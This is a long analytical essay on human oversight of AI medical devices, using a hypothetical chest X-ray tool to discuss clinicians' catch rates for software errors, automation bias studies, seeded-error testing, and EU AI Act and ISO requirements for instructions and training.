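The working draft of July 2026 also has an annex on AI-enabled health software. Earlier drafts had described a development life cycle for AI. IntuitionLabs reports that the annex is informative and adds no mandatory requirements, so an auditor could not fault a company for ignoring it. A company can still use the annex to plan its work on training data, monitoring and retraining.

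### What usability tests could show

Usability engineering is the obvious place to look for the catch rate. It means studying how people will use a device and designing it so they can use it safely. Under IEC 62366-1, the company describes the users and their surroundings, works out which mistakes could cause harm and writes scenarios where they might happen. It tries early versions of the screen on a few users and changes what confuses them, which the standard calls formative evaluation. In the final, summative evaluation, intended users work through the scenarios that matter for safety on the finished design.

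The X-ray company could use a list of images on which the tool has missed some collapsed lungs as one scenario. Radiologists would read the images as they would at work, without knowing which results were wrong, and the company would count how many of the misses they found. The company would already have the right participants and screen.

Usability tests often produce no such figure. Since device malfunctions don't count as use errors, a team may test the radiologist only with a working tool. She shows that she can open an image, understand a flag and dismiss it. This is evidence that she can overrule the tool, but not that she will know when to.

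Standards have also long separated using a device from practising medicine. The 2007 edition of the usability standard, since replaced, did not apply to clinical decisions about using a device. ISO 14971 likewise excludes decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. These exclusions make sense because a manufacturer can't decide whether a given patient needs an X-ray. But they also make it easy for the manufacturer to treat whatever a radiologist concludes from the image as her responsibility alone. It can't reasonably do so while also counting her conclusion as one of its own risk controls.

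Most usability tests are also too small to estimate how often clinicians catch a tool's errors. They are meant to reveal problems with a design, for which fifteen participants may be enough. If radiologists find 16 of 20 misses, the observed rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. If the tool misses 20 cases per 10,000 X-rays, a rate at the lower end would leave roughly nine patients undiagnosed instead of four. If the observed rate stayed at 80 per cent, the company would need about 230 of the tool's misses to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 75 per cent. Collecting that many would take about 115,000 X-rays. Having several radiologists read the same misses helps, but it doesn't add more kinds of missed collapse.

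Test conditions also differ from ordinary work. In the example, the tool misses a collapsed lung once in 500 images. A radiologist who reads 50 images an hour would encounter one such miss every ten hours, so a realistic test with 20 misses would take 200 hours. Companies will therefore put many more errors into a short session. A volunteer who finds three missed collapses in the first half hour knows what to look for and will probably do better than a tired colleague who hasn't seen the tool fail for a week.

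The 2007 edition also allowed a company that had followed the whole process to presume that the remaining usability risks were acceptable, unless objective evidence showed otherwise. This was reasonable for a pump with a confusing keypad, but it works badly for a clinician's check on an AI tool, because a company that hasn't tested radiologists with wrong AI results has no evidence against the presumption.

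IEC TS 62366-3, the planned usability guidance for AI devices, was at the committee-draft stage in August 2026, according to *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute. According to the abstract, it will contain tutorial information and guidance on applying IEC 62366-1 to AI and machine learning. It would help companies carry out the existing process and is not meant to replace it. It would be most useful to the X-ray company if it explained how to write scenarios in which software that is working as designed gives a wrong answer, and how many such answers a test needs, but neither topic is in the abstract.

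### Whether to give the credit

Despite these difficulties, a risk file should give some credit for a clinician's check. Radiologists do find errors, and a file that ignores this is inaccurate. It also treats a tool that flags cases for a radiologist as no safer than one that reports normal images without review. Shojaei and colleagues' prostate tool does the latter, at least for the clearest negatives. They cite a 12.5 per cent reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage, but no radiologist can catch a cancer at that stage in an image the tool has removed. The company that makes such a tool should have to count every cancer it misses this way, with no reduction for a clinician's check.

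For some errors, the clinician's check is also the best control available. Lowering the tool's threshold reduces its misses but increases false flags, and no setting brings both to zero. Counting the check as a safety measure gives the company a reason to help clinicians catch more of the tool's errors. If a clearer screen raises the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent but the risk file is not allowed to reflect this, a manager will find it hard to justify the cost.

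A flagging tool that is right nine times out of ten may leave some patients worse off than they would have been without it, because radiologists come to trust it and the images it misses wait at the bottom of the list. If the tool stops flagging anything, someone will probably notice within a day, and radiologists will read the list as they used to. Some manufacturers would argue that a flagging tool can't do much harm, because a hospital whose tool fails completely is back where it was before it bought one. That argument is weaker when the tool misses only some images.

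The most serious objection is that a company can easily count the same check against many risks. A risk file might contain forty risks and name the radiologist's review as the control for twenty-five of them, such as a missed lung collapse, an image of the wrong patient, a flipped image or a flag on a skin fold. Each entry looks reasonable by itself, but together they rely on one person checking twenty-five things in the half minute she may have for an image. ISO 14971 requires the company to evaluate the overall remaining risk as well as each individual risk, and the overall evaluation would be the time to count how many risks rely on the same reading.

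A catch rate measured with rested radiologists will not hold if a hospital doubles their workload, and it may also fall as they get used to a tool that is usually right. The company should record the test conditions next to the rate, including the number of images per hour.

The company can decide how much evidence the check needs by calculating each risk with the catch rate set to zero. If the result is still acceptable, the radiologist is an extra safeguard and a rough estimate of her catch rate is enough. In the example, the result is 20 missed patients per 10,000, which is four times the limit. The tool's safety therefore depends on her, and the company should measure her catch rate on the tool's own misses and use the lower end of the confidence interval. If she found 16 out of 20, the lower end would be 56 per cent. That would leave nine patients per 10,000 undiagnosed, which exceeds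 the company's limit and makes the tool unfit for release.

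## Testing whether trained clinicians catch the software's errors

Researchers in several medical specialties have measured how often clinicians catch an AI tool's errors, mostly in laboratories. In one experiment, led from a Beijing hospital, forty clinicians from twenty hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI tool's diagnosis on the screen and once without, and the order of the two readings was random.

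With the tool, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and wrong readings fell from about 1,020 to 290 out of 8,000. In 132 of those 290, or 45.5 per cent, a clinician who had been right without the tool accepted its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

That share is probably too high, because people who read a difficult scan twice don't always reach the same conclusion. Clinicians changed from right to wrong in 1.7 per cent of all readings, but in 0.8 per cent they changed from wrong to right even though the tool was wrong. If chance produces about as many changes in each direction, the tool caused only about half of the 132 errors.

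The researchers had tried to prevent these errors. Before the test, they explained how well the tool performed, showed examples of its wrong diagnoses and warned clinicians not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The screen also showed the tool's confidence in each diagnosis, yet clinicians were misled most often when it was only 25 per cent. Twenty of them gave interviews afterwards, and all denied that the tool had misled them, so a hospital can't rely on asking its staff to detect automation bias.

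The setting was artificial, since the clinicians looked for a single injury and no patient's care depended on their answers. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company and had developed the tool.

### What experience and training changed

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures are weak evidence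 of how large the effect is in practice.

Experience also gave some protection in the knee study. The tool misled the average specialist on 1.6 of the 200 scans, the average trainee on 3.1, and the average doctor from outside the specialty on 4.5. But doctors from outside the specialty also gained the most, because the tool corrected an average of 36 errors for each of them, compared with about four for each specialist. A hospital that let only specialists use the tool would reduce automation bias but lose most of the benefit.

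Experience may help clinicians less on a busy shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, found that they relied more on the AI's suggestions under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

The effect of training is harder to assess because everyone in the available trials received it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according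 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20 points. That average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

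So a 20-hour course did not protect these doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Help at the moment of decision may work better than a training course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The approach also depends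 on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A radiologist who can no longer read an X-ray well without an AI tool will have trouble noticing the tool's errors. Most of the evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video as the doctor watches.

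Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have lost a fifth of their ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the tool may be less motivated and focused without it, a problem that extra practice might not solve.

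The tool may not have been the cause. Colonoscopies at these centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which could significantly affect how many they found. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

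Newer work has not confirmed the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used a detection tool. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

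| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The study can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Most of the doctors had also used the tool for only about a hundred colonoscopies, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer after it was removed.

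*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a single centre. Detection in rooms without the tool did not decline over that period, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about this study, points out that doctors without the tool found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. It argues that the difference is too large to be due to chance, but the patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching did not account for.

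Together, these studies make a large, rapid loss of skill unlikely, though a smaller or slower one remains possible. They measured how well doctors work without the tool, not whether doctors notice what it misses.

### Where clinicians and software did well together

The strongest evidence for human reading with AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with suspicious areas marked on the image.

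Radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The final results, from January 2026, also counted interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the extra detections were accompanied by more missed cancers.

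MASAI tested the software as part of a programme that had specialised radiologists, assigned a second reader where the risk was highest, and followed up women with normal results. The trial does not show how often radiologists caught cancers that the software had scored as low risk, and its results may not apply to a hospital that buys the same software without the rest of the programme.

Pathologists also did well in a randomised crossover trial of AI for lung tissue samples, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In 9.1 per cent of 5,264 readings with AI, they corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong without it. Changes for the worse were less common.

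Benefits can also disappear in routine use. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which colonoscopy tools raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. At her own hospital, a three-month trial of one such tool found no significant difference (40.1 per cent with the tool and 41.8 per cent without it), and her unit stopped using it.

### When the software is more accurate than its overseer

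A clinician who can override software can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let a be the share of cases the software gets right, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. The accuracy of the two together is then

a + (1 − a) × c − a × w.

A clinician's overrides do more good than harm only if w is smaller than c × (1 − a) / a, where w is the share of the software's correct answers she wrongly overrides, c is the share of its errors she corrects, and a is the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose she corrects 60 per cent of the errors. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit on w is about 3 per cent. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. When the company improves its software, her overrides can therefore start to do more harm than good even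 if she performs as well as before.

The clinicians in the knee study stayed well within the limit, but those in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did not. In that experiment, 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with their sources and could change their own. Both studies published counts that can be compared.

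| | Knee scans | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone, correct | 87.2% | 70.8% |
| Software alone, correct | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Clinicians with software, correct | 96.4% | 82.6% |
| Software's errors where the clinician's final answer was right (c) | 67% | 34% |
| Software's right answers where the clinician's final answer was wrong (w) | 0.7% | 10.4% |

The clinicians in the knee study did better with the software than they or the software did alone. The doctors in the dermatology study also improved with the software, but they would have scored almost five percentage points higher by accepting every answer it gave. They gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the software got wrong, but the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right.

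One probable reason is that the knee clinicians were nearly as accurate as the software to begin with, so they had more to contribute. The dermatology doctors had also given their own answer before they saw the software's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Such reluctance is a drawback of asking clinicians to decide first, which is often recommended to guard against automation bias.

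The sources beside each answer affected how often doctors corrected their own mistakes and how often they rejected the software's. When doctors were wrong and the software was right, they accepted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34 per cent if they did not. When doctors were right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92 per cent of cases if they thought no source supported the software's, but in only 35 per cent if they thought one did. The last figure is based on 23 cases.

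Trials with general language models had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with access had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

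These results don't justify removing the clinician. The trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. A model that does well on these cases may do worse when the notes are incomplete or describe the wrong patient, and a doctor at the bedside is better placed to notice those problems. But the models in these trials are old for late 2026, and fewer overrides of a newer model would probably be harmless.

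A radiologist can override the X-ray company's tool by adding a finding it missed or by dismissing one it flagged, and the two have different consequences. In the company's example of 200 collapsed lungs, a radiologist who catches 80 per cent of the tool's 20 misses finds 16 more patients. If she also dismisses 9 per cent of the 180 correct flags, she misses 16 others, and her overrides do not increase the number of collapsed lungs detected. The hospital could let any radiologist add a finding but require a second reader before anyone dismisses a flag. This would keep most of the benefit of her overrides but take up a second reader's time.

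Another approach is to hide the software's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, the researchers calculated that hiding the software's diagnoses for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42 per cent of the misleading events and lost only 3 per cent of the corrections. They chose the 16 scans and estimated the benefit using the same data, so the real effect is probably smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that hiding doubtful outputs helped when the human was more accurate than the software, but that showing everything was better when the software was more accurate.

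### A test with known errors

Since c and w differ so much between studies, a company or hospital has to measure them for its own tool and staff. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist, which might include whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and count how often they detect and override wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap, but the clinicians in the knee study and the doctors in Pakistan would all have passed a check on whether they had been taught to question AI. The empirical test costs more and needs people who know how to run experiments. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running the empirical test where the checklist gives no clear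 result.

For the X-ray tool, the test could use ten radiologists, each of whom reads 200 archived X-rays with the tool's output on the screen. At 50 images an hour, this takes four hours. The set contains:

- 10 collapsed lungs that the tool missed;
- 10 false flags;
- 20 correct flags;
- 160 normal images that the tool correctly left unflagged.

The test should use errors the tool actually made. If the organisers simply remove the flag from an obvious collapsed lung, most radiologists will notice it, and the test will overstate how often they catch the tool's real errors. The company can find misses in its test data and complaints, and a hospital can find them by comparing the tool's output with later CT scans. Someone outside the test must establish the right answer for every image, either from a CT scan or from two specialists who agree.

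The test should include false findings by the software, because a radiologist who believes one may order needless scans or treatment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one such finding. Nine radiologists read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart.

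The X-ray test should also compare readings made with and without the tool. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a radiologist missed a collapsed lung because she relied on the tool or because the collapse was hard to see. The readings without the tool also provide a baseline for skill, which the hospital can measure again a year later. Half of the radiologists should start with the tool and half without. The people who mark the reports should not know which ones were written with the tool. The protocol of the trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify?*, likewise kept the assessors from knowing which group each doctor was in.

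The organisers also need to record the time per image, because a radiologist could catch nearly everything by spending five minutes on each. In the knee study, doctors from outside the specialty took 16 seconds per scan without the tool and 9 seconds with it. The catch rate is needed to judge whether the faster reading was efficient or careless.

### How much the results can show

A pilot in which two radiologists caught 16 of 20 misses would be as imprecise as a small usability test, with a 95 per cent interval of about 58 to 92 per cent by Wilson's method. The table below uses the same method and shows invented results for all ten radiologists.

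| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's misses caught, with the tool on screen | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| The same images caught without the tool | 88 of 100 | 80–93% |
| False flags rightly dismissed | 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| Correct flags wrongly dismissed | 6 of 200 | 1–6% |

If the company's risk calculation assumes that clinicians catch at least 75 per cent of the software's errors, a test in which they catch 80 out of 100 is not enough, because the true rate could be 71 per cent.

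The uncertainty is greater than the table shows because a hundred readings by ten people are not a hundred independent results. A careless radiologist may miss several collapses while a careful one misses none. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of results per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With m = 10 and a modest r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The hundred readings then give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval for the catch rate widens to about 67 to 89 per cent. Readings of the same image by different people also tend to agree, so it is better to test with many different software misses.

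The drop from 88 to 80 suggests automation bias, but the organisers should look at the individual changes. For example, radiologists might have caught 12 collapses only without the tool and 4 only with it. If the tool made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 times in 100. Such a result would be weak evidence of automation bias at best, and the hospital should collect more readings before making any expensive changes.

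The same test could finally show whether training improves the catch rate. The hospital could randomly assign radiologists to take a course on the tool's errors either before or after the test. It would need to run the test for a long time or recruit partner hospitals, because reliably detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent takes almost 300 of the tool's misses in each group, even before allowing for the design effect.

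Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. A large change in staff is a good reason to repeat them, and so is an update to the tool, because the new version may make errors that the staff have never seen.

### Rare errors, awareness and ethics

The four-hour test shares a weakness with usability tests, because the radiologists are on their guard and the software has missed a collapse in one image in 20, rather than one in 500. People searching images also tend to overlook more targets when targets are rare, so the test probably overestimates how often radiologists catch these misses in practice.

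Seeding errors into everyday work, as the company can do with its complaints reviewer, measures more accurately how often clinicians catch the software's errors. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. A hospital could add one archived image with an abnormality the software missed to each radiologist's list every week. A radiologist who reads 1,000 images a week would see about three such misses instead of two, so the errors would stay rare. Ten radiologists would produce a hundred results in ten weeks.

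This method can't cover errors that nobody has discovered yet. The organisers can guess at some, such as failures that might follow the purchase of new X-ray machines, and use artificial images to test whether clinicians catch them. They should run and report these tests separately, because the catch rate for imagined errors is weak evidence of how often clinicians catch real ones.

A live test must never change the output for a patient who is waiting for a result, because removing a correct flag to see whether the radiologist notices could kill someone. The test images should come from past patients, with new names and dates. The system must keep the test reports out of real patient records and away from the wards, so that an emergency doctor doesn't see one and start looking for a patient who doesn't exist. The organisers should tell the radiologist that an image was a test as soon as she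 has signed her report, and suspend the test when the department is overloaded.

Like the complaints reviewer, the radiologists should know that such tests take place, but not when. Secret tests would damage trust once discovered, and any extra care radiologists take with each image because they know about the tests would be welcome. Depending on national law, a hospital may also need approval from an ethics committee or an agreement with staff representatives.

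The hospital must decide in advance who sees individual results. If managers use them to discipline people, radiologists will protect themselves by reporting doubtful findings on every image, which will raise both the catch rate and the number of needless CT scans. One radiologist's results are also too few to judge her by. Even a reader who normally catches 80 per cent of the software's misses has about a 12 per cent chance of catching six or fewer out of ten. It is fairer to give each radiologist her own results privately and publish only the department's. A very low score is an exception, because patients may be at risk. The head of radiology should then arrange a larger supervised test before judging her competence.

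## Passing oversight duties from the manufacturer to the hospital

The company's risk calculation depends on radiologists whose employment and reading pace it doesn't control. It can influence them only through the tool's design, its instructions and any training it offers. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act govern the instructions and the design, and ISO 13485 adds a requirement on user training. The 2026 amendment postponed both articles but, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left the Act's core requirements unchanged, so the company can already design for them.

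### What the company builds and what it leaves to the hospital

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the tool's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Before selling the tool, the manufacturer must build measures into it where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

The lock on unfinished reading lists is a built-in measure. A limit on how many images a radiologist reads in an hour is a measure for the hospital to implement, because the company can't enforce it. The button that dismisses a flag is harder to classify. Many hospitals display AI results in another manufacturer's image viewer, which may show the flag but send no dismissal back to the tool. In that case, radiologists can't use the override the company designed. The company should support the viewers its customers use, or tell a hospital before the sale which viewer the tool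 needs.

It is usually cheaper for a manufacturer to assign an oversight measure to the hospital than to build it into the product. Article 9 of the Act discourages this by ranking design above information and training, as ISO 14971 does. The manufacturer's assessment of its oversight measures also belongs in the technical documentation, as VDE notes, so the notified body can ask why the instructions require radiologists to do something the software could have done.

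Article 14 also lists what the tool must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies the list to the X-ray tool.

| Ability | The company could build in | The hospital would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A list of known weaknesses, one click from every flag | Time to learn them, and a place to report odd results |
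| Remain aware of automation bias | No "normal" label on unflagged images | Regular tests with known errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | An outline of the suspected lung edge | Practice on images from its own X-ray machines |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Buttons to dismiss a flag, add a finding and restore an image's place in the list | A rule that nobody treats a patient on the flag alone unless the case is too urgent to wait |
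| Stop the tool | A switch that puts the list back in order of arrival | A person on every shift who may use it |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical paper on penalties for failed oversight, describes Article 14 as a capability standard because it requires a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. The paper argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. That is true if the regulator inspects only the product, since inspecting a dismiss button doesn't show whether anyone will press it at the right moment. A company that has tested radiologists with the tool's real errors can offer better evidence.

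The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five because, under the Act, the overseer need only be able to stay aware of the tendency. In the knee scan experiment, the tool misled clinicians even though they had been warned. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. A paragraph in the manual about automation bias might satisfy the Act's wording but have little effect on how anyone reads an image.

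*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns each ability into questions for the people who build and run a system. It deals with hiring software, but several of its questions suit a hospital, such as whether the system offers alternatives rather than a single prediction, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether updates draw on overseers' disagreements with the system. The last is especially useful to the X-ray company, because each finding a radiologist adds may be a collapse that the tool missed. Another of its questions is what information overseers receive, such as confidence scores, though these gave poor protection in the knee study.

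Article 14 requires a procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, which takes more than adding a switch. If the X-ray tool stops adding flags, radiologists may assume that the new images contain no suspected collapses. In a safe state, images would return to their order of arrival, those the tool had not analysed would be marked, and every reading screen would show a notice.

### Instructions for use and user training

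Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a European Society of Radiology statement (Kotter, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), describes what these should include, such as the tool's intended purpose, performance, known limitations, oversight measures, maintenance needs and the foreseeable ways of misusing or misreading it. The instructions must also state what data the tool needs and who should use it, for example a doctor, nurse or technician.

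The society recommends adding a model card, a short document on how a model was developed and what it can and can't do. The card should include the age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. Suppose the card for the X-ray tool shows that hardly any of the training images came from patients lying down. Many patients in intensive care can't sit up, and air collects in a different part of the chest when a patient is lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see. A hospital that reads the card would know not to rely on the tool for these patients. Radiologists also need to know what to do with each image, which the card doesn't cover.

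Under clause 7.2 of ISO 13485, the company must determine any user training needed to ensure the device's specified performance and safe use. Before committing to supply a customer, it must also make sure that this training is available or planned. The company therefore shouldn't promise the tool to forty hospitals by the end of the quarter if it can train staff at only ten by then.

Radiologists need training even though they can already read an X-ray, because they don't know which collapsed lungs this tool misses. Clause 6.2 requires the company to check what its own staff have learned, but clause 7.2 doesn't require this check for users. If the risk file counts user training as a risk control, ISO 14971 requires the company to verify that the training is effective. The doctors in Pakistan made many errors after a 20-hour course, so the company should not assume that a one-hour video with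 a certificate reduces risk until somebody has tested its effect.

### From "trained professionals" to a usable specification

Instructions for medical software often restrict its use to trained professionals. This wording is safe for the manufacturer, but it gives hospitals almost no guidance, and they can comply without changing anything. It doesn't specify whether an emergency doctor counts as trained, what the training must cover, or whether a professional needs five seconds or a minute to review an image.

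A usable specification lets the hospital tell whether it can comply. The example below is for the version of the X-ray tool that flags suspected cases, and its figures are invented. The last column shows where the company could get each entry.

| The hospital needs to know | Specification | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who may oversee the tool | A specialist radiologist who reports chest X-rays every week. A trainee may do so if a specialist reads the same images that day. | The people who took part in the test with known errors |
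| What they must know | The tool looks only for a collapsed lung, so an unflagged image may still be abnormal. It misses small collapses behind a rib and flags skin folds. Each reader first works through 40 practice images, 10 of which the tool got wrong. | Test results, sorted by type of error |
| How long a check takes | 72 seconds per image on average, or 50 images an hour. A radiologist reads every unflagged image within two hours of its arrival. | Reading times in the test; the clinical safety lead's judgement of how long a missed collapse can wait |
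| When not to trust the output | Patients under 18 or lying down, patients with a chest drain, and images from machines that are not on the company's list | Gaps in the training and test images; complaints |
| How to stop it | One click dismisses a flag. The radiologist on duty may switch off the whole tool at any hour without asking anyone, and then phones the company. | Usability tests in which radiologists had to find the switch without help |

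The catch rate in the manufacturer's risk file holds only for hospitals that follow the specification. Nobody has established a general limit on how fast a radiologist can read and still oversee a tool properly, and Kotter and colleagues call for research on mental load to find such thresholds. Until then, the manufacturer's best figure is the reading pace from its own test.

A hospital can use the figures to check its staffing before it buys. Suppose one radiologist is on duty from six in the evening until midnight, 25 chest X-rays arrive each hour, and scans from other machines leave her only 20 minutes an hour to read them. At the specified pace she reads about 17 and falls 8 behind every hour. If she reads them in order of arrival, an image that arrives after ten o'clock waits more than two hours. She needs 30 minutes an hour to keep up. The hospital could not have found this shortfall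 from a requirement for "trained professionals" alone. The delay affects the unflagged images, and Kotter and colleagues warn more generally that triage tools may put some groups of patients ahead of others.

The manufacturer should move some exceptions out of the instructions and into the software. An X-ray file normally contains the patient's age and the model of the machine, so the tool can automatically withhold its output for children and unlisted machines. The radiologist then has to remember only the exceptions that the software can't detect reliably, such as when a patient was lying down but nobody recorded it. A radiologist on a night shift is far more likely to remember three exceptions than twenty.

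A company can misuse a precise specification to protect itself. It could require two specialists to examine every image for three minutes, knowing that no customer will do so, and then point to the instructions when a patient dies. This reduces the company's legal exposure but not the risk to patients. Article 14 gives some protection, since the measures a company leaves to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to implement. The company should test the specification at two or three hospitals for a few weeks and record how often staff depart from it. If staff break the two-hour limit every evening, the company has to change the tool or the risk calculation, because stricter wording in the manual won't help.

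### What buyers can find out about human use

A hospital that wants to know whether anyone has tested clinicians with a particular tool will find little in public documents. In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 of these summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. It excluded 586 with no relevant evidence and assessed the other 519 against six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare.

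The principle closest to human oversight is usability. A summary met this principle if it explicitly addressed how people interact with the AI, how the device fits into clinical work, what clinicians thought of it or how they performed in usability tests. Only 136 of the 519 assessed summaries did so (26.2 per cent), or about 12 per cent of all those screened. The share of assessed summaries that met it fell from 36.2 per cent in 2021 to 16.2 per cent in 2025. Much of the evidence cited general usability standards such as IEC 62366. Salih and colleagues less often found an evaluation of how clinicians worked with the AI or how far they trusted it. Only 18 summaries described any method for explaining the output.

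These figures cover only what companies make public. The confidential files that the FDA reviews may contain usability tests that are not in the summaries, and Salih and colleagues warn against treating missing evidence as proof of non-compliance. The fall since 2021 may partly reflect a different mix of devices or shorter summaries. Even so, buyers have less public information to rely on each year, while hospitals have far more AI products to choose from.

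European buyers of the X-ray tool would probably find even less, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The hospital should therefore ask for the test report before it signs a contract, and check that it states how many errors the tool made in the test, what qualifications the readers had and how fast they worked. A company that based its specification on a test can send the report the same day, so one that can't produce a report has probably guessed the figures.

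### Draft standards on human oversight

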